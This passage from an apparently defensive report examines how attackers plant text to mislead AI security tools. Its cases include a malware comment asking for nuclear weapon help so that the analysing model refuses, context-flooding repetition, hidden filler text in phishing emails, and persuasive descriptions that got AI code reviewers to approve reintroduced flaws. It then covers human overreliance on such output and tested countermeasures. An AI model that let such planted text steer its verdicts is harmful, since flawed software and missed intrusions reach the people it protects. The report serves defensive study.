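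*GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon, a request that language models normally refuse. ESET believes the group hoped that a model analyzing the script would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

ESET also mentions a malicious JavaScript package in which the attacker repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the repetition could use up that space before the model reached the harmful part.

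### When the explanation is missing

An attacker can benefit from stopping the analysis without convincing the model that a file is safe. How much the attacker gains depends on what the rest of the system does when the model fails to answer. If the system releases the file or puts the alert at the bottom of the queue, the attacker gains as much as from a benign verdict. If it sends the file to a person, the attacker gains only a delay, but can lengthen it by sending more files.

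Suppose the furniture importer's tool examines 500 files a day and fails on ten of them for ordinary reasons, such as file size or a lost connection. An eleventh failure would not stand out. If a person spends 15 minutes on each failed file, the usual ten take two and a half hours. An attacker who caused another 40 failures would add ten hours of work and delay the review of other alerts.

An analyst can check a false explanation against the file. A missing explanation leaves nothing to check, but it is easy to notice if the tool reports it clearly. A partial explanation can be more deceptive than either, because the analyst may assume it covers the whole file. For example, a model that stops at a decoy comment may still describe the harmless lines above it.

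ESET therefore advises companies to find out what their tools do when a model refuses or cannot finish, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese news report. A missing answer should prompt further checks, and no single model should have sole authority to decide that code is safe.

Gemini's handling of suspicious emails comes close to the first part of this advice. According to a Google help page, Gemini may decline to summarise a group of emails if one contains malicious content, and it warns the user about the risk. The warning gives the user a reason to be careful, which a general error message would not.

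Models can also refuse without an attacker's involvement, since security teams routinely ask them about harmful code. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns that the safeguards behind these refusals could derail an investigation, whether by accident or because an adversary triggers them deliberately. It argues that organisations should be able to choose safeguards that suit their work.

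### How common the practice is

The best published count comes from Fetterman, who traced the technique across 84 malware samples in four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos found the samples with a toolkit for hunting and classifying AI-related malware, which it released with Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026). The count shows that the practice extends beyond a few isolated experiments, but the share of malware that uses it can't be calculated because the count comes without a total.

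The count also covers only malware with natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis, which is how Fetterman defines the category. It would exclude a program with a false identity but no instruction, like those that Choi and colleagues made. Such programs might be rare, or common but harder to recognise.

In Talos's tests, the most successful techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and the average across all techniques was presumably lower. Choi and colleagues' false identities succeeded far more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though different files and test conditions may account for much of the difference. Neither result measures how often malware fools a deployed tool.

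*Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* quotes Wescott telling IT Brew that Sublime had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of filler text in emails in one week. He had first noticed the tactic about three months earlier. Bertiger and Wescott put the familiar direct order to ignore previous instructions at less than 1%. They don't say exactly what the percentage is of, but it is probably the prompt injections Sublime sees, since Scholten and Filar say that the subtler kind accounts for almost all of them. Without the number of emails Sublime scanned, these figures cannot show how often an ordinary company receives such a message.

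Wescott also said that Sublime had not seen the filler text work. This is useful evidence about Sublime's system, but a vendor is more likely to notice the attacks it catches than the ones it misses. Suppose 100 phishing emails contain hidden text, and the text gets 20 of them past the scanner. If the vendor publishes examples only from the 80 it caught, every published attack will be a failure, although the true success rate is 20%. The vendor may learn about the 20 it missed only if a recipient reports one or somebody searches the delivered mail for hidden text.

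Talos reduces this problem by searching for the text itself, whether or not a scanner has flagged the file, but it can search only files that somebody has collected. Vendors also have a commercial interest in what they publish, since a company that sells AI protection benefits from showing that attackers target AI tools and that its product caught the attacks.

Gemini is the only product named in these cases for which a published demonstration shows hidden text distorting the output. Proving the same for a malware scanner would require running it repeatedly on the same file, with and without the text.

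### The inserted text as evidence

A hidden message to an AI analyst can itself strengthen the case that a file or email is malicious, as the injections apparently did in the email experiment by Hasan and colleagues. Suppose 1% of all emails are phishing, and one in 1,000 phishing emails contains such a message, compared with one in a million legitimate emails. Among 100 million emails, 1,000 phishing emails and 99 legitimate ones would contain it, so an email with the message would have about a 91% chance of being phishing, instead of 1%. The true rates are unknown, but a rare feature can be strong evidence if honest people almost never use it.

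Scholten and Filar list the forged browser data first among the top signals their system found in the document-sharing email. Ordinary software can also search for inserted text before a language model reads the item. For example, a single search for FRUITSHELL's comment would find the original script and the nine others that reused it.

Software can extract text meant for an AI analyst, but deciding whether that text is suspicious can be harder. Fetterman argues that the technique is always detectable because the text has to be in plain language for the model to read it. However, legitimate marketing emails also contain hidden text, such as the preview line that an inbox shows beside the subject, and a security bulletin may quote a prompt injection in full to warn its readers. An analyst therefore has to consider where the text appears and whether the sender had an honest reason to include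 it.

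## How people judge explanations that are wrong

A distorted explanation does harm only if somebody acts on it. In most of the experiments on emails, logs and malware, researchers did not show the model's output to analysts. The evidence about how readers respond comes from other studies, in which researchers planted the errors or the model made them without an attacker's influence.

Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the furniture importer's tool gives 1,000 verdicts and 950 are right. An analyst who accepts them all makes 50 errors. A more suspicious analyst catches 25 of the wrong verdicts but also overrules 10% of the right ones, which leaves 25 errors from overreliance and adds 95 from underreliance, for a total of 120. General suspicion is therefore a poor way to correct overreliance. Either kind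 of error can let an attack through, since an analyst can wrongly accept a "benign" verdict or wrongly reject a "malicious" one.

### Trust in persuasive wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) recruited 205 adults at a US university and through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 exam questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an answer and a short explanation from an AI. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. One of Meta's Llama models wrote the explanations, under instructions to persuade the reader that the given answer was correct.

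Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for the rating. The researchers then calculated what they call the trust miscalibration gap, or trust gap for short:

ΔT(q, s) = average trust when style s supports a wrong answer to question q − average trust when q has a right answer

If people rate their trust in the wrong answer at 4.2 and in the right one at 5.4, the gap is −1.2, and they have evidently noticed a difference. A gap of zero means that they trust both equally, and a positive gap means that they trust the wrong answer more. The formal definition compares a persuasive explanation with a plain one, but in the experiment right and wrong answers came with explanations in the same styles. The gap therefore mainly measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, and is a weaker measure of how much persuasion increased their trust.

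| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI in general | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, and the difference of 0.06 could be chance. The difference grew to 1.29 when they relied on their own knowledge. Wrong answers still averaged 4.47 in that case, above the middle of the scale, so some participants must have been confident in false beliefs.

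Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on an explanation cannot detect that the answer is wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because participants were grouped by the reason they chose after seeing the answer. Suppose 100 people read a wrong answer about the epiglottis and 20 of them know the anatomy. Those 20 will probably give their own knowledge as the reason, which leaves the explanation group with the 80 who were least likely to notice the error. Some people who spotted a flaw will still be in that group, because the option covered both convincing and unconvincing explanations. But the comparison of 4.53 with 4.59 still mostly involves people who didn't know the answer.

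Counting every rating avoids the problem. The published group averages then come to 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones on a seven-point scale. People did notice a difference, but it was small, at about 0.4 points.

### Hard questions and expert language

How well people noticed depended heavily on the difficulty of the question, which GPT-4o had rated in advance.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
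|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 |

People trusted wrong answers over a point less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. By subject, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones in health (by 0.34 points) and business (by 0.51), but at least a full point less in history, law and mathematics.

Fan and colleagues also report that explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. The two most persuasive combinations of styles had both features, with trust gaps of 0.91 and 0.86. The evidence is better for citations than for tone. Four of the ten most persuasive combinations cited sources or statistics, and none of the ten least persuasive did. A neutral tone appears in six of the top ten but also in six of the bottom ten. Comparisons within subjects favour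 neutral language over flattery or sympathy in most fields, so tone probably has some effect, but it did not make up for a style's other weaknesses.

Most explanations of security verdicts already have this style. A model that calls a malicious file benign will normally explain its verdict in calm, technical prose and cite function names or log fields, so an attacker doesn't have to ask for this style.

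### From exam questions to security alerts

Applying these numbers to a SOC is risky because the participants were not analysts and had little opportunity to check the explanations. The survey warned them whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left it more than five times. Participants therefore had to trust an explanation that cited a textbook and its catalogue number, whereas an analyst can check a claim about an email by opening its headers.

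The experiment also measured trust by ratings alone. Participants didn't have to decide anything, so a 5 might mean that a person would have acted on the answer or only that it sounded reasonable. An analyst who finds an explanation plausible may still open the file because company procedures require it.

Fan and colleagues suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, where time pressure could make people less careful. This is hard to justify for analysts, whose training and access to evidence should have the opposite effect. However, three quarters of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and trust fell as the session went on. People using a tool that is nearly always right would not have this reason to become wary, which supports the lower-bound reading.

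The result on difficulty probably carries over best to malware analysis. An analyst knows a lot about malware but can't know in advance whether an unfamiliar program is malicious, and checking an explanation of machine code takes much longer than checking where a link leads. Judging the program is therefore hard, and the analyst may have little besides the explanation to rely on.

### Sources and contradictions

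In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictitious AI named Theta. Theta's replies included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. Each participant saw each of these four versions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

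| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The percentages for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the differences within each column are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. For wrong answers without sources, the rise of 4.6 points could be due to chance on its own, but agreement rose by 8.7 points when sources were present, and the overall effect was statistically significant. Sources were helpful, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

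Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer. With an explanation and no sources, right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and wrong answers 5.51. This closely matches the near-tie that Fan and colleagues found. It includes all participants, so sorting them by their reasons cannot have produced it. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 27.6% after also seeing an explanation.

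Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three of the 12 questions, so the difference may only mean that those questions were easier. Looking for contradictions also offers little protection when a false account has misled the model, because the model's reasoning can stay coherent, as Wilson found.

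Sources helped even though people seldom opened them. Participants clicked on a link in 318 of the 1,232 cases that offered one, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, but those who didn't click did worse, at 24.2%. Some of this difference may be because careful people were more likely to click.

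The links led to real, mostly accurate web pages that Theta's errors had not affected. In a security tool, a claim's source may be the attacker's own text. If the explanation of the importer's email says that the supplier is changing mail providers and cites the email as its source, an analyst who opens the email will find that sentence there.

### Working with a model on emails and network traffic

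Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied security tasks, though again without professional analysts. In one task, 34 people from varied backgrounds judged three emails alone and three while questioning Llama-2-7B, one of the models Kuikel and colleagues tested. In the other, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity but had never done intrusion detection judged two network traffic records alone and two with GPT-4.

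| | Phishing, alone | Phishing, with model | Intrusion, alone | Intrusion, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that people caught | 91% | 94% | 59% | 75% |
| Alarms that were right | 73% | 77% | 73% | 78% |

On a score that combines the two measures, people with a model did better than either people or the model alone in both tasks. The phishing gains are small. The larger gain in intrusion detection may be partly due to practice, because everyone in that task worked alone first, while the researchers varied the order in the phishing task. Each person also saw only two network records in each condition, so a slightly easier pair could also have raised the score.

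Tariq and colleagues counted how people responded when the model disagreed with them.

| Response to the model's advice | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer after right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

The last two rows are underreliance and overreliance. People who were wrong turned down right advice in 36% of 22 cases in the phishing task and 30% of 20 cases in the intrusion task. The counts don't give a similar rate for wrong advice because they leave out people who received it and kept a right answer. Wrong advice was also less common, with wrong classifications in 9% of Llama-2-7B's replies and 13% of GPT-4's. The smaller numbers in the last row therefore don't show that people were good at resisting wrong advice.

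How firmly the model expressed itself influenced both mistakes. In the phishing task, the odds that a person followed the advice were about 4.8 times as high when the model stated its conclusion in definite terms. Detail was a poor guide to accuracy, because 98% of the replies pointed to specific parts of the email but only 79% classified it correctly. One participant said that the AI "convinced me to change my mind (easily)".

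An attacker can gain from either habit. A reader who suspected a file accepts a confident "benign" verdict, and a reader who saw nothing wrong may not be persuaded by a hesitant "malicious" one. Choi and colleagues' false stories made GPT-5.5 Pro less confident about some files that it still called malicious. A team that counted those verdicts as successes for the tool could still miss the attack if the analyst dismissed a tentative warning.

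### What professionals do with language models

Records from working security teams describe how analysts use models, but contain less about whether analysts notice the models' errors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study by Singh and colleagues, in which 45 analysts at one organisation put 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the questions were about commands, mostly what a command does or how to write one, and 22% were about writing or editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), whose researchers worked as analysts in a security operations centre while observing colleagues use an AI assistant, adds that the analysts in Singh's study made the decisions themselves.

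An analyst can still be misled by a model's explanation even when the analyst, not the model, makes the decision. An analyst who asks a model what a suspicious command does may be pasting in text that an intruder typed, and may then base the decision on a reply that leaves out the harmful part.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* also describes a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote on its own often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Omissions therefore occur even without an attacker. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together were more readable and consistent, and could take the analysts less effort. Improving a summary as a co-author is easier than finding what is missing from one that looks finished.

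Professionals worry about this. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for reports and other repetitive work, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Participants said that as they delegated more to models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks through overreliance. The interviewers had shown them a list of risks that included overreliance, which may have encouraged them to mention it. The interviewers deliberately left prompt injection off the list, but participants repeatedly raised it. The interviews recorded people's fears, and their behaviour might differ at the end of a long queue of alerts.

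Satisfaction is an even weaker guide. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) describes a Microsoft trial with administrators, who manage a company's computers and accounts and are not SOC analysts. The assistant saved them about 18 minutes on average with accuracy held constant. But they overestimated the time saved, and all agreed that the assistant had improved the quality of their work.

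Experts can also like the explanations of a system that detects attacks poorly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists LogPrompt, a log-analysis system whose explanations six experts rated between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5. LogPrompt scored at most 0.45 out of 1 for detecting anomalies as logs arrived. The experts may have rated outputs other than the failed detections, but a team that bought a tool because of such ratings would learn little about what the tool misses.

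### Planted errors in a phishing queue

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) comes closest to testing professionals on wrong explanations. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial evaluated the company's own phishing agent. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 real emails into malicious and non-malicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could read its explanations. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no sign of an AI. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, with those it called malicious first, but did not see its verdicts.

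The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. To create a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a phishing email to non-malicious and attached an explanation the agent had written for a harmless email of the same type. For instance, a message that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono made sure no detail in the explanation obviously conflicted with the message. Each analyst's queue contained one missed attack and one false alarm.

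| Email and the agent's verdict | Right with the agent | Right in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, labelled malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, labelled non-malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Phishing, wrongly labelled non-malicious | 54% | 83% |

Of the analysts who each saw one attack falsely labeled safe, 46% missed it (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. False "malicious" labels had no clear effect. Perhaps the analysts checked alarms more carefully than all-clears, since they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

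The analysts had reason to rely on the agent's non-malicious verdicts. They had been told, correctly for this queue, that about 95% of these verdicts were right, and their own accuracy on harmless emails rose by 21 percentage points. In a queue with 19 harmless emails, relying on the verdicts means about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attack would do. An attacker can also make the 95% figure misleading. It is an average across emails, and the agent is usually wrong about emails from a phisher who has found text that deceives it.

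The 29-point difference cannot be attributed to the explanations alone, because the verdict appeared on the main screen while the explanation was in a separate text file that an analyst could leave unopened. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the false all-clear always came after the five emails that the agent called malicious. Results from the group that saw the same order without verdicts could have settled whether order mattered, but the breakdown by type of error omits that group.

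The trial's large gains apply to the agent's normal workflow, in which people read only the emails it calls malicious. Bono calculated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many if the agent were less accurate and attacks more common. In both cases, about 83% of the improvement came from the shorter queue and only 17% from the verdicts and explanations. Analysts found 88% of attacks with a perfect agent, compared with 79% in the control group. With an agent that missed one attack in five, they found 70%, which Bono could not distinguish from the control group's result.

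In the trial, analysts who saw a false all-clear from the agent still caught the attack 54% of the time. Nobody would catch it if the agent had closed the case. Bono argues that analysts add little by reviewing all-clears because they tend to agree with them. But with the less accurate agent, having analysts read the whole queue would have raised the share of attacks found from about 70% to 81%. A company could still reasonably decide against this, since the extra reading takes time and most of the mail would be harmless.

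None of these studies gave professional analysts an explanation that an attacker's text had distorted, and we know of no published experiment that did. Bono's swapped explanations are a useful approximation of a false all-clear, but a real attack could have a larger effect, because the analyst also reads the attacker's text, which could seem to confirm the explanation. The effect could also be smaller, because Bono removed obvious conflicts between explanation and email, and an attacker cannot edit the model's output to do the same.

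Saved outputs from the attacks on emails, logs and malware could be used in a direct test. One group of analysts could judge the items unaided, another could see only the verdicts, and a third could see the verdicts with the distorted explanations. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of the explanations. The test should include items with a correct "malicious" verdict and a summary that leaves out part of the attack. For these items, scoring only the analysts' labels would not show whether an investigation began in the wrong place.

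## Ways for an analyst to check an explanation

An analyst can test a reassuring explanation even when nothing in its wording looks odd. Suppose security software at the furniture importer raises an alert about a computer in the accounts department. At 2:10 a.m. a scheduled task started a program, which sent 2.1 gigabytes to an address that no computer in the company had contacted before. The model labels the alert benign. Its explanation is that the task belongs to the company's backup software, which was sending its nightly copy to the software maker's storage server. In fact, an intruder wrote the program and is using it to copy customer records.

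An analyst could verify the program's identity without relying on the model, trace each statement to its author, repeat the analysis with the attacker's text removed, consult a separate detector, or judge the alert before reading the explanation. Researchers have tested some of these checks, mostly in code review rather than on security alerts, and the others are still proposals.

### Verifying the program's identity

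The explanation depends on the claim that the program comes from the backup maker. Windows can show whether the file has a valid digital signature and whose certificate produced it. If the maker did not sign the file, the claim has no support beyond the file's own text.

Besides the signature check, Choi and colleagues propose that software compare the file's name, size and version format with those of the genuine product and, on Linux, check which software package the file came from. All of these checks are still proposals. The signature matters most, because they gave their malicious files version numbers and sizes that suited the products the files imitated.

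A valid signature shows who made a program, but not who is using it or for what purpose. The intruder could run the genuine backup software and have it send data to a private storage account. To catch that, the analyst would have to ask whoever manages the backups whether the destination is approved. That answer may not come until morning, whereas looking up a signature takes seconds. A person would also have to check legitimate programs that have no signature.

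### Tracing each statement to its author

A provenance display would show which field each statement came from and who determined that field's content. For the importer's alert, it might look like this:

| Statement in the explanation | Field | Who determined the content |
|---|---|---|
| The program comes from the backup maker | Company name in the file | Whoever built the file |
| The task makes a nightly backup | Task description | Whoever created the task |
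| The data went to the maker's server | Domain name | Whoever registered the domain |
| The program ran at 2:10 a.m. | Start time | The operating system |
| None | 2.1 gigabytes sent to a new address | The firewall |

The explanation reports the first three fields accurately, but the intruder wrote all of them. An analyst who only compared the quotations with the record would find no mistake. Even the start time is reliable only if the intruder could not alter the computer's logs. The firewall's record is better evidence because the firewall is a separate machine.

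The last row shows why the display should include fields that the explanation does not use.

Software can do some of the checking. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that gives each piece of evidence an identifier. The model must cite at least one identifier in every paragraph and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. Software then checks that the identifiers exist and that amounts and dates match, and returns faulty drafts for correction. This would catch an invented transfer, but it would pass the statements about the backup software, since the fields exist and the quotations are accurate. A security tool would also have to record who could write each field. Pandey and Bhujang offer a starting list of log fields that an attacker could write: user agents, web addresses, the contents of requests, domain names that a computer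 looked up, and attempted usernames.

A model's own citations are unreliable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a test in which a model named the lines that supported its answer. The lines counted as verifiable if the same question, asked about those lines alone, produced the same answer. Roughly half of the citations failed. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that even a relevant citation may not support the claim. For example, the task description is relevant to backups, but it doesn't establish that this transfer was one. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) adds that an investigator must be able to match a citation to a particular preserved record; a guess about which record the model meant is not evidence, even if it is correct.

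Tracing also fails if the planted text influenced the model but does not appear in the explanation. Breitinger and colleagues put plain-text notes on a disk image, a copy of a computer's storage. The notes alone made a model relabel photographs it could not see. In another demonstration, the model identified the note, considered it and complied anyway. They warn that human review fails when there is too much material for the examiner to read everything the model reads.

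Checking five statements in each of 860 closed alerts would take about 72 hours at one minute per statement. Labelling the fields automatically would take much less time, but someone would have to set up the labels for each type of log and keep them current. For security alerts, this kind of display is still only a proposal.

### Repeating the analysis without the attacker's prose

The analyst could replace the task description and the file's own description with a neutral placeholder, keep the times, addresses and data volume, and run the model again. If the verdict changed to "suspicious", the intruder's text probably produced the first verdict.

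The best test of this measure comes from code review. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) reversed the fixes for 33 known security flaws from 20 real software projects. They submitted these changes to AI review tools with persuasive descriptions, revised the descriptions after each rejection, and won approval for 32 of the changes. Removing the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Also removing the submitter's summary message and code comments restored it in another 12. The other four changes had passed review without persuasive text, so removing it could not help.

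An analyst should run both versions of an alert several times, because one rerun is not enough to show that the text made the difference. When Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted the approved changes without altering them, one tool failed to approve them again in 24% of reruns and the other in 34%.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends removing comments before a model examines a script and comparing any claims of safety with what the code does. The company did not measure how well either defence works. It tested only how comments affect detection, by adding false safety notices to 100 malicious or abusive scripts and giving them to seven models. Detection averaged 67% without the notices, 53% where they made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% where they made up more than 25%.

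The 53% may partly reflect file size. A few comments make up less than 1% of a script only if the script is long. Models detected 12–18% of scripts over three megabytes, with or without the notices. Removing comments would not help a model find a few harmful lines among thousands of harmless ones.

Removing text can also remove evidence, as Thornton found when he deleted code comments. In a log, an intruder's command may be the attack itself. The shortened version should therefore supplement the original analysis rather than replace it. Analyzing it requires at least one more model call. The remaining fields can still mislead, such as a domain name that resembles the backup maker's.

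*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) suggests similar controls for a tool that searches logs: removing content suspected to be written by attackers and comparing the output of repeated runs. It presents these as possible additions, not tested defences.

### Consulting a detector that uses other evidence

For the importer's alert, a network monitor could compare the 2.1 gigabytes with the computer's usual traffic. It would not read the task description, so the intruder's story could not influence it.

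Thornton tested a similar combination by giving models the findings of static analysis tools, which examine code for known flaws without running it. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models caught 47% of the flaws they had missed without this help. The setup favoured the method, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the collection. All the samples were flawed, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the extra findings would cause.

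A conventional tool is not an independent check if it relies on the attacker's text. One review tool that Alexopoulos and colleagues attacked searched the code for a function that makes displayed text safe. They put the function's name in a comment, where it had no effect, and the tool found it there and accepted the change although the flaw remained. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes tools that drop a finding, or skip a whole file, when the code contains a particular marker, which anyone writing the code can add.

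Suppose a model and a detector each miss 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 4% of attacks will get past both. If the same text misleads both, as many as 20% could. Adding the detector also costs money, and people have to investigate when it disagrees with the model. If it raises no alert, that is weak evidence of safety, because it may not cover that kind of attack.

### Judging the alert before reading the explanation

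The analyst could look at the evidence and record a provisional decision before opening the explanation. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which these measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did. The participants were not security analysts, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

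People dislike the extra effort of checking an explanation. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. Too much disruption can also increase mental load and harm performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *ContextBuddy* (2025) notes that experienced analysts may also become too distrustful and reject good advice. That paper's own study of intrusion alerts instead showed evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer.

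An analyst who judges the alert before reading the model's explanation can still be misled by the intruder's task description. The first screen the analyst sees should therefore show the firewall's record and other data the intruder could not write. This check takes the most human time because someone has to judge the alert from the beginning, so it suits serious alerts and random samples better than the whole queue.

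### What ALERT-BENCH found about automated investigation

A company could have an agent gather the evidence for these checks, but the agent may stop too early. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH to measure this. The benchmark replays four days of recorded network and computer activity that includes a multi-stage attack. An agent receives one alert at a time and can search for related alerts, look up events involving an address or user, count alerts over a period and look for unusual patterns. It chooses its own searches, decides when to stop, and closes or escalates the alert.

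The main test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The best, a single pass with up to three searches, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One agent, which chose each search based on the previous result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Empty searches do not explain all the wrong closures, since 391 of the 602 across the five methods followed investigations that had found records.

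Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions during review but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 and overturned 132. The agents also searched about as often before closing an alert as before escalating one, although a closed alert may receive no further attention.

An investigation can also look thorough without finding new evidence. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 tests based on 129 patterns of real incidents, warns that agents may only restate the alert. An explanation that repeats the intruder's task description likewise adds no evidence.

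Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among three model roles. The first plans searches, which ordinary software runs, and commits to a verdict with cited evidence. The second challenges that verdict without seeing the first role's private reasoning. The third decides or requests more searches. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it.

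AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and was right about 99.3% of the alerts it closed. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other methods. It cost about 11 cents per alert, against under 2 cents for the cheapest method.

Dividing the work into roles may not account for most of this improvement. Tsegai and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were real attacks. On 300 of the alerts, the first role alone scored 0.917 and the full system scored 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. The first role already had instructions to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision, not to take an empty search as evidence of safety, and to treat signs of scanning in the alert itself as a possible reason to escalate.

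The collection was also easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those rules would have caught all 220 without a false alarm, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms. In a second recorded attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms, which is encouraging but a small test.

The recordings contain the attackers' web requests, but Tsegai and colleagues added no text meant to mislead a model. AIDA's miss rate could therefore be much higher when attackers plant a false account of their activity. AIDA requires positive evidence of a harmless cause, but this may not help, because a false account would supply such evidence. AIDA records which search produced each piece of evidence, but not who wrote the contents.

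### How 95% of closures can be right while most attacks are missed

Suppose the importer's tool handles 1,000 alerts, 50 of them attacks, and closes every alert it labels benign. It labels 90% of the 950 harmless alerts benign. The table compares the tool's results at its normal miss rate, 10% of attacks, with its results after manipulation raises that rate to 86%.

| | 10% of attacks called benign | 86% of attacks called benign |
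|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed | 855 | 855 |
| Attacks closed | 5 | 43 |
| Total closed | 860 | 898 |
| Closures that are right | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| Attacks that reach an analyst | 45 | 7 |
| All alerts that reach an analyst | 140 | 102 |

The 86% comes from the experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro called 30 of 35 malicious files benign. Using it here means assuming that every attacker adds text that works equally well, so it is a bad case rather than a forecast.

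Most closures are still right because harmless alerts greatly outnumber attacks. Even if the tool closed the alerts for all 50 attacks, 855 of its 905 closures, or 94.5%, would be right. A manager who saw only this percentage could think the tool was working well even though no attack was reaching an analyst.

The more useful measure is the share of attacks that reach a person. To estimate it, the team could run staged attacks or examine a random sample of closed alerts. A sample of 100 would contain about five attacks on average with manipulation and 0.6 without it. Reviewers would need to work from the evidence, because reading the explanations first could lead them to repeat the model's mistakes.

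### Rules for closing and escalating

Closing an alert makes sense if the expected cost of missing an attack is lower than the cost of a review. If p is the probability that the alert is an attack, M the cost of a missed attack and R the cost of a review, the condition is:

p × M < R

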